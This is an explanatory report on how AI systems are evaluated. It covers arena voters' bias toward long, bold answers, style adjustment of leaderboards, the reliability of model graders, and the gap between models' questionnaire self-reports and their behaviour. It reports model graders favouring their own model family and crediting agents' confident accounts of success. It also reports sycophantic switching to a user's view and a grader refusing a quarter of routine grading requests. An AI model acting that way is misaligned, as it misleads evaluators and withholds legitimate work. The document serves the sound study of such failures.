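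### A preference for length and formatting

Most human verdicts on chatbots come from visitors to arenas, where two anonymous models answer the same question and the visitor votes for the better answer. These visitors have much less at stake than maintainers, who have to keep working with the code they accept.

These voters tend to choose the longer answer. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot and asked visitors to compare the chatbots' answers. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

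Answers with more formatting also tend to win more votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It measured the difference in bold text between the two answers in standard deviations, which show how much that difference typically varies. One standard deviation more bold text went with 27.0% higher odds of winning when bold was considered alone. The figure fell to 19.0% when the analysis included other formatting, such as headers and lists, and to 11.0% when it added length and language. Because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, the votes cannot show how much each feature contributes.

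The preference for bold text also varies with the length of the conversation and the type of task. When people voted after a single question, the same difference in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of a response winning the vote, compared with 7.4% when they had asked several. People who read more of a conversation may pay less attention to its appearance, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. In translation tasks, bold text showed no clear advantage.

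Human voters' preference for longer responses varies by setting. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports no significant effect of length on human votes in SciArena, an arena for scientific questions. But *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports that human judges of speech models favoured longer responses by 12.9%.

Scale AI's voters preferred answers that took longer to load, though loading time is not part of the text. Scale AI suggests people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Which side of the screen an answer appears on seems to matter much less, since the model labelled A won 49.94% of the votes on Compar:IA.

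### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Voters who favour long answers can change the ranking, because some models write much more than others and gain more from this preference. To correct for this, arenas extend the method that turns votes into scores.

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

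P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B, chosen to best fit all the votes. Arenas then convert these strengths to a scale with an average of, for example, 1,000, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another is predicted to win 64% of the votes between them. Adding 50 points to every model's score wouldn't change any prediction, because only the differences matter. A score of 1,100 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are good.

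In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, published a version that also accounts for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for the difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

For length, d is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers. A 20-token difference gives a d of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The method estimates g, the weight voters give to length, at the same time as the strengths. Headers, bold text and lists have their own terms. The adjusted strengths predict which model would win if the two answers had the same style.

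Length had by far the largest weight. In the units Huang and colleagues use, the arena's 2024 figure for length was 0.249 per standard deviation. If two models are equally strong but one always writes answers one standard deviation longer, that model will win 56% of the votes, which is worth about 43 points.

With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the arena's default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later adjusted for tone and emoji as well, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

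The changes can be much larger, as two other leaderboards show. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The Compar:IA ranks come from its live site on 27 July 2026.

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank by raw votes | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Scale AI | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Scale AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Compar:IA | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
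| Compar:IA | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

A model's rank depends on which features the evaluator adjusts for. In Compar:IA's research data, adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, it rose 43 places, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

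### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

A long answer may win because people like length, or because it contains something useful that the short one leaves out. In the second case, adjusting for length penalises good work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule this out, and give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better.

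In their arena, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its chatbot and three more days to improve it. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's reference model to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The scores are adjusted for length and formatting, but the gain is still hard to interpret. The new answers may have been better, since 61 tokens are often too few for a useful reply. The adjustment may also have been too small. On Compar:IA, a difference in length mattered far more between short answers than between long ones, which a single weight for length may not capture.

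Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusted rankings agree better than raw ones with benchmarks that do not rely on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. The ranking adjusted for formatting also agreed slightly less than the raw one with six other benchmarks, though all these differences could be due to chance. The 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, whose positions changed so much on the live site.

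Better agreement with benchmarks would not show which of the two explanations is right, because an arena is meant to measure what people prefer. Only an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content could do that. Until someone runs one at scale, Zilinskas and colleagues' proposal to publish both rankings side by side seems sensible. If a model does well on both, style probably explains little of its position.

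### Expertise, time and disagreement

Graders can easily see a response's length and formatting, but they often need knowledge and time to find its errors, and even experts miss them. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions. The reviewers missed many of the flaws that OpenAI found in a later audit.

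Arena voters can be educated and careful. Chiang (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found good agreement between crowd votes and expert raters, and 88.6% of Scale AI's voters have a college degree. But a law degree is little help in checking a proof, and arena users seldom ask for proofs. Only 4.0% of the prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard were reasoning tasks, and 12.4% were coding tasks. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten in the human vote. The voters may have failed to recognise its ability, or they may have wanted something else from a chatbot.

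Some voters barely read the answers, so Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both, and excluded people who usually voted too fast. These and other checks removed 23% of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. The arena also included trick questions in which one answer was off-topic, and voters chose correctly in 100 of 102 cases. But an off-topic answer is obvious at a glance, so passing this test does not show that someone has read closely enough to find a factual error.

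Careful graders can disagree about qualities that are a matter of judgement, such as boldness and deference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found only modest agreement between people who rated the same response on such qualities, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

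## Model graders

Evaluators often need to grade thousands of outputs, and careful human grading takes time, so many use a language model instead. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model grader had explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### From prompt to score

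The evaluator gives the grader an output, instructions, a scale and sometimes a reference answer. The grader returns a verdict, which a program turns into a score. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's simplest prompt, the grader has to rate a sentence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) and return the number in a fixed format. When the grader checks an exam answer, it also receives the question and the correct answer, and it returns true or false.

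Grading scales vary between studies and even within them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for summaries but from 1 to 3 for answers based on retrieved documents.

The scoring program can use a grader's reply only if it contains a verdict in the expected format. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 model graders choose which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of these requests, and another 22.4% of its replies did not fit the required format. Among the other graders, only Claude Opus 4.7 refused a noticeable share (5.1%). The evaluator has to decide whether to count such replies as failures, ties or missing data, and this choice can change the score, as it can when the test software crashes.

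### Accuracy and leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested how much the grader's set-up matters. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then checked each answer against the reference answer. Each model used three prompts (a minimal one, one with brief guidance and examples, and a long one with detailed rules), each at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 set-ups.

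On average, the graders were 96.5% accurate, and the 60 designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. But graders with similar accuracy made different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it wrongly accepts an answer. At 50% leniency, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

| Grader | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
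|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 69.4% | 75 | 33 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 43.2% | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | 65 | 93 |

Each of the ten graders gave 3,600 verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency was 56.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra's, the largest gap between any two graders. The final score would differ much less, because leniency describes only a grader's errors and both graders made few. Gemini accepted 230 more answers than Terra, so it would have scored the model that wrote them about 6 points higher, which is still enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores.

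The prompt also affected leniency, which fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The long prompt told the graders to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response with any critical error. Leniency may therefore have fallen partly because the long prompt changed what counted as correct, from a correct answer to a correct answer with sound reasoning.

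The graders made more errors with the long prompt than with the minimal one (475 against 406 in 12,000 verdicts), but the errors with the long prompt almost cancelled out. With it, the graders overstated the share of correct answers by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2.1 points with the minimal prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts, which is reasonable when each verdict needs to be right, but the long prompt might be better for estimating only the overall rate.

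The effect of the prompt varied by grader. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.1% with the minimal prompt to 93.7% with the long one, while Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly more accurate and no stricter. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 96.4% at the low setting and 96.5% at the medium one.

### Labels from the graders' own votes

The accuracy figure depends on reference labels that came partly from the graders. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave an answer the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated that verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and they decided the other 47 by hand.

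This procedure guarantees a high average accuracy. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so their accuracy on those is 100% by definition. At least 90% of the designs agreed on another 124 answers, so average accuracy on those cannot be below 90%. A person chose the labels for the remaining 47 answers, and average accuracy on those was 64.4%. Even if every design had been wrong about all 47, the overall average would still have been at least 90%.

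The true accuracy is probably much closer to 96.5% than to 64.4%, because the 47 answers are the ones the graders disagreed on. But any mistake that all the graders share counts as a correct verdict. If they were all wrong about 12 of the 429 unanimous answers, the real average would be 2 points lower. Having the reference answer in the prompt makes shared mistakes less likely, but still possible. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that the labels weaken their findings on accuracy. The 6-point gap between Gemini and Terra is unaffected because it depends only on how many answers each accepted.

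### Ratings and the choice of scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models used that scale and three others (−3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), and the researchers converted those ratings to the 1 to 7 scale. The four scales, three prompts and ten models gave 120 designs for each set of sentences.

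The measured bias is the average difference between the grader's ratings and the human ones. Its absolute value averaged 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Changing only the scale moved the bias by an average of 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest change was 0.93 points, for toxicity.

Most of the problem came from the scale that runs from −3 to 3, on which the graders overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the graders probably treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. If a grader gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3, the score converts to 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the error. Without this scale, the largest change was 0.29 points.

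A small average bias can hide large errors on individual sentences, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. VADER and TextBlob, two older programs that estimate sentiment from word lists and rules, had average biases of 0.05 and 0.02, smaller than the language models' 0.07. But their scores for a typical sentence differed from the human rating by 1.18 and 1.46 points, compared with 0.37 for the language models.

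No model was consistently the best grader. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth out of ten in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but among the bottom three on the 0–100 scale. A grader that did well in one published comparison may therefore do badly with a different prompt or scale.

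### The same question in other words

The long and minimal prompts contained different instructions, so some change in the verdicts is to be expected. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed only the wording. For example, they used one yes-or-no question about whether a statement is "factually correct" and another about whether it is "accurate".

Their benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The graders check facts, rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, and choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each grader judged every item twice with one wording and twice with another. The repeats matter because a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. The cost of rewording is therefore

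cost = agreement between repeats of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings

Claude Haiku's judgments of coherence matched 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

| Task | Answers allowed | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 5.7 points |
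| Better chatbot answer | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers regarded a loss of less than 2 points as too small to matter. They grouped the graders by developer before testing the average losses against this threshold, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. The average loss clearly exceeded 2 points for coherence and factual accuracy, but the evidence was too weak to show this for the other two tasks.

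The five-point scale accounts for most of the instability in coherence ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the instability fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. This fits Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that the finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, came slightly closer to the human ratings. Two ratings are more likely to differ on a fine scale, but each difference can be small, so a fine scale is better for averaging ratings than for applying a pass mark.

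Random variation can make a grader look less sensitive to wording than it is. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku through agent software instead of calling it directly, the measured loss of agreement from rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4 on coherence. The grader's agreement with itself on the same wording had dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%, so rewording had less agreement to reduce. The table therefore leaves out graders that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task.

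No one outside the study has confirmed that each pair of instructions asks for exactly the same judgement, so some of the changed verdicts could come from real differences in meaning. None of the 25 graders is an OpenAI model. The study measures how often verdicts change but not in which direction, so it cannot show whether rewording raises or lowers the overall rate.

An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers withdrew, shows how a test of graders can go wrong. It always put the correct option first, so a grader that answered "A" every time looked perfectly stable and accurate. One of its prompts also reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look more sensitive to wording than it was.

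### Favouring relatives

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient grader in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, was checking answers from another Google model. They suggest that it may have favoured the answers for that reason. Their data cannot show whether it did, because every answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash may be equally lenient with all models, which would be a source effect, or lenient only with Google's models, which would be a model-by-source interaction.

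*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to tell the two apart. It used four model families (series that share a developer and a design): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a grader from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No model graded its own answers.

Each comparison awards one point, which goes to the answer that wins in both orders or is split equally if the two orders produce different winners. A grader's support for a family is the average number of points it gives to that family's answers. Because every comparison awards one point, a grader's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

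A common way to measure favouritism is to compare a grader's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen grader gave Qwen 0.620, which left an average of 0.460 for the other three families, a gap of 16.0 points. The Yi grader gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a gap of −0.4 points. By this measure, the Qwen grader looks heavily biased and the Yi grader looks fair.

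Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest, so even a fair Qwen grader would have preferred Qwen's answers. A better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the grader. The other three graders gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.544 and Yi's an average of 0.421. Each family's own grader scored its answers 7.6 points higher than the others did.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other graders | Corrected lift | Common statistic |
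|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 points | about 6 points |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 points | about 16 points |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points | about 6 points |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 points | about 0 points |

The algebra follows the model of a score as a sum. Support from grader j for family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is the family's general strength and g(j, c) is the interaction between grader and family. There is no term for the grader's severity because every grader has the same number of points to award. The b terms add up to zero across the families, and the g terms add up to zero across the families and across the graders. The three other values therefore average minus one third of the value for the family in question, and the two statistics for family f are

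common statistic = 4/3 × (b(f) + g(f, f))

corrected lift = 4/3 × g(f, f)

Unlike the corrected lift, the common statistic includes the family's strength. In the data, the common statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength as estimated by the Bradley–Terry model, which arenas use to turn votes into scores. The correlation for the corrected lift was −0.24. Correlations based on four families are imprecise, but the algebra shows that the common statistic would include family strength in any study with this design.

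When an evaluator asks for ratings or accept-or-reject verdicts, the grader's severity affects the results. To find out whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours Google's models, the evaluator would have to compare how leniently it grades them with how leniently it grades other developers' models, then make the same comparison for the other graders.

### How solid the family effect is

The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen grader lowered the average to 3.7 points.

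Each model family's strength is estimated from the graders' own votes, so a bias they all share would be counted as quality. To check this, two people with training in the field compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They agreed on 266. Adding their shared verdicts to the analysis barely changed the graders' estimated preference for models in their own family, so differences in quality that people can see do not seem to explain that preference. The graders matched the shared verdicts only 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

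Graders may prefer answers from their own model family because those answers are more familiar. Language models assign a probability to each word or part of a word in a text, and answers from a grader's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per word, as those from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Something else could still make an answer both more predictable to a grader and more likely to be preferred, so this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

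All four families are open-weight models from 2024, and the main run used compressed versions of them. The study did not cover commercial models, or tasks such as mathematics and programming where the grader can check the answer. The method for measuring favouritism applies to current graders, but the figure of 3.4 to 8.4 points may not.

### The order of the answers

In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. The Gemma grader changed its verdict in 78.8% of cases, Yi in 53.4%, Llama in 47.3% and Qwen in 42.1%.

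Random inconsistency cannot explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a grader chooses one of the answers with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50% (when p = 0.5). A higher rate means that position affects the verdict. If a grader ignores the content and chooses whichever answer comes first with probability q, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)² when the order is swapped. In that case, Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time.

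Giving each answer half a point when the verdict reverses after the answers are swapped prevents a grader's preference for the first position from helping either model. It also discards any family preference in those comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, the average lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They do not treat this as a better estimate, because keeping only those verdicts changes the mix of graders and questions. Qwen, for example, contributes far more of these verdicts than Gemma.

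Newer graders seem much less affected by position. Awuni and colleagues' graders chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. *JudgeSense* tests many newer models and also shows each pair in both orders, but no grader chose the first option more than 60% of the time, and the typical figure was close to 50%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because human raters found a clear winner in each *JudgeSense* pair, and order matters most when two answers are close in quality. An evaluator comparing two strong models would still be wise to have each pair graded in both orders.

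### Who sits on the panel

Evaluators often combine several model graders to reduce the influence of any one of them. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, averaging three graders built on different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Adding the second grader helped most, and adding more than three helped little. Using one model with three different prompts helped less than using three different models.

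The choice of graders on a panel can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four model families with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two models being compared. The result, whether a win or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these changes, because replacing any grader will alter some close decisions. A panel of only Gemma graders disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, probably largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

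Li, Wang and colleagues choose a different panel of graders for each item. They train a program on human scores to predict which graders are likely to agree with an expert, using features such as the length and complexity of the text. The graders with the highest predicted reliability form the panel, and those predicted to be more reliable get more weight. On summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, these panels agreed better with human scores than any single grader or fixed panel did. The method needs enough human scores to learn from, and will reproduce any bias in them.

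A large panel of model graders can provide less independent information than its size suggests. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### When the developer's model is the grader

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research its AI model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is based on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person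 supervises.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They rated 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above.

These figures depend heavily on where the grader draws the line between close direction and supervision. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, just below that line. If the grader read the scale slightly more generously and moved a tenth of that work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results show that a different grader or longer instructions can cause this kind of shift even when the grader isn't obviously inaccurate.

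The increase since February is stronger evidence than the level. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, a constant tendency to rate too high could not by itself explain a rise from less than 1% to 26%. A change in the records could still distort the trend. As agents do more of the work, they may also write more of the messages and documents that describe it, and model graders tend to accept an agent's confident account of its own success.

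It is harder to tell whether Claude favours Claude. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points, but they measured which of two answers a grader prefers. The index rates how much of a task an AI did, so their figure cannot be used to correct it. The obvious test is to have models from other developers, and people who don't work for Anthropic, rate a sample of the same records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics. Confidential work records are difficult to share with a competitor's model, but human evaluators inside the company could rate a sample without any records leaving it.

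For its January 2026 report on how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised conversations, including how successful Claude had been.

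## What models say about their own tendencies

A model grader needs transcripts, which take time and money to produce. A questionnaire takes much less of both. The evaluator asks a model how cautious, honest or agreeable it is and treats the answers as a measurement. Psychologists have long used this method on people, and many researchers now give language models the same questionnaires.

### From statements to a score

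The most common personality questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory, whose 44 statements cover five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so researchers reverse those ratings (a 2 becomes a 4) before averaging the ratings for each trait.

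A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) collected 27 answers to each statement. It combined three system prompts (instructions given before the conversation) with three temperatures (settings for how random the wording is) and repeated each combination three times.

Reversed statements help correct for agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any statement. Suppose a model rates everything one point too high. If a trait has four ordinary and four reversed statements, the errors cancel. With five ordinary and three reversed, the trait score is 0.25 points too high, and with no reversed statements it is one point too high.

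Reversing the wording of some items doesn't correct for socially desirable answers. A model that always gives the more flattering answer will agree that it is considerate and disagree that it is rude, and both answers raise its agreeableness score. Han and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models scored unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. They also compared six models before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, and found higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism afterwards. Such a profile could still be accurate, because this training also makes models more polite, but the questionnaire alone can't show whether it is.

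The question format also affects the answers. Han and colleagues cite work in which models' apparent cultural values depended on how researchers laid out the survey. One precaution is to repeat each question with the options in a different order.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Researchers often check a questionnaire by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the answers to statements about the same trait rise and fall together. For k statements,

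alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers vary independently, the two variances are equal and alpha is 0. If they move together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer the Big Five Inventory while playing 30 different characters, such as a retired businessman or a bus driver. The average alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits, about the same as for people. But the correlations between the models' trait scores and their behaviour on tasks in separate conversations were between −0.07 and 0.07.

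A language model can produce a coherent questionnaire profile regardless of how it behaves, because it has learned from text which statements go together. For example, people who call themselves organised usually call themselves reliable as well. A novelist could use the same knowledge to fill in a coherent questionnaire for an invented character.

### Two different predictions

"Self-reports predict behaviour" can mean that one model's answers and behaviour change together when its circumstances change. It can also mean that the model with the highest self-reported score shows the most of the behaviour. These are separate claims, as an invented example shows. Three models rate their own caution from 1 to 7 under two system prompts, and a log records how often each one chooses the cautious option.

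| Model | First prompt: stated caution, cautious choices | Second prompt: stated caution, cautious choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 60% | 5, 80% |
| B | 4, 40% | 6, 60% |
| C | 5, 20% | 7, 40% |

Within each model, higher self-ratings go with more caution, so they correctly predict the effect of the prompt. But model C has the highest average self-rating and is the least cautious, and ranking the models by self-rating gives the exact reverse of their actual order. These self-ratings would therefore help a developer predict what a new system prompt will do, but would mislead a buyer choosing between models.

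### Broad traits and five measures of behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predicted the behaviour of 12 models that had been through assistant training, using tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them. Turning over more cards counts as taking more risk.
- In a test of implicit bias, the model matches words for two social groups with attributes such as "good" and "bad".
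- In a test of honesty, the model answers factual questions, some about invented things, and states its confidence. It later reviews its answers and states its confidence again. This gives two measures, one of whether the confidence matches the accuracy and one of whether it stays the same.
- In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The measure is how often the model switches to the user's side.

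For each model, the researchers estimated whether behaviour rose or fell with each of the Big Five traits and with self-regulation, which has its own questionnaire. They then checked whether the direction matched the one found in people, as it would half the time by chance.

The share of matches ranged from 45% to 62% by trait and from 45% to 57% by task. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored between 43% and 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance. Each model's score is based on at most 30 directions (six traits times five measures), so chance alone would usually give a score between 32% and 68%.

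In this test, Han and colleagues count a model's self-report as matching its behaviour only if the two are related in the way they are in people. If a model took fewer risks whenever it rated itself as more extraverted, its self-report would help predict its behaviour, but they would count it as a mismatch.

The scores may also have contained too little real variation to predict anything. The researchers varied only the prompt, temperature and repeat within each model. Kocielnik and colleagues later used the same kind of variation and gave the questionnaire twice under matching settings. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. With reliability that low, even a perfect link between traits and behaviour would have produced a correlation of at most about 0.1 to 0.3. The near-chance result therefore shows that small fluctuations in a model's trait scores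 don't predict its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's typical score is accurate.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem because it changed the self-reports greatly. They told models to be agreeable, or to have strong self-regulation, and tested whether the answers or the behaviour could be used to identify which models had received the instruction. With the other traits held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by between 37 and 81, depending on the wording of the persona prompt. For sycophancy, the multiplier was between 0.95 and 1.4. The self-regulation persona also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on behaviour in the card game. Part of the contrast is unsurprising, because the persona prompts used words associated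 with the traits the questionnaire measures.

### Statements matched to scenarios

A card game tests something much more specific than a general statement about being considerate. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) removed this gap in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by building the behavioural test from the questionnaire itself.

They started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that made sense as advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should try to put themselves in that person's shoes. For each statement, Gemini 3 then wrote 16 requests for advice, each offering a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but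 has not checked their savings or work schedule.

Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained after the check. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the share the checkers rejected rose from 8% to 87%, so the scenarios seem to match their original statements.

Each of 25 models answered every request 20 times and had to recommend one of the two actions in no more than two sentences. A model grader recorded the choice, and the behavioural score is the share of replies that recommended the action showing the trait. To compare these scores with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of ten human raters agreed. A model that generally favours quick decisions may still advise against a plainly reckless one, so scenarios with an obvious answer would have made accurate self-reports look wrong.

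All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results can only be compared loosely, because a rating of 3 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular share of recommendations. Comparing how the models rank is fairer, but the models that rated themselves higher on a trait were often not the ones that showed more of it.

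The models may have been too similar for any questionnaire to rank them well. Even where people were evenly divided, an average of at least 83% of replies from ten models of different families recommended the same action.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether each model was more likely to act on statements it agreed with more strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less it acted that way. Random variation is unlikely to be the main reason, since more than 90% of a model's 20 answers to the same request usually recommended the same action.

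The test is a limited measure of behaviour. Most models hedge and present both options unless instructed to choose. Recommending an impulsive purchase to a user also differs from making one on the user's behalf.

### Questions about one behaviour

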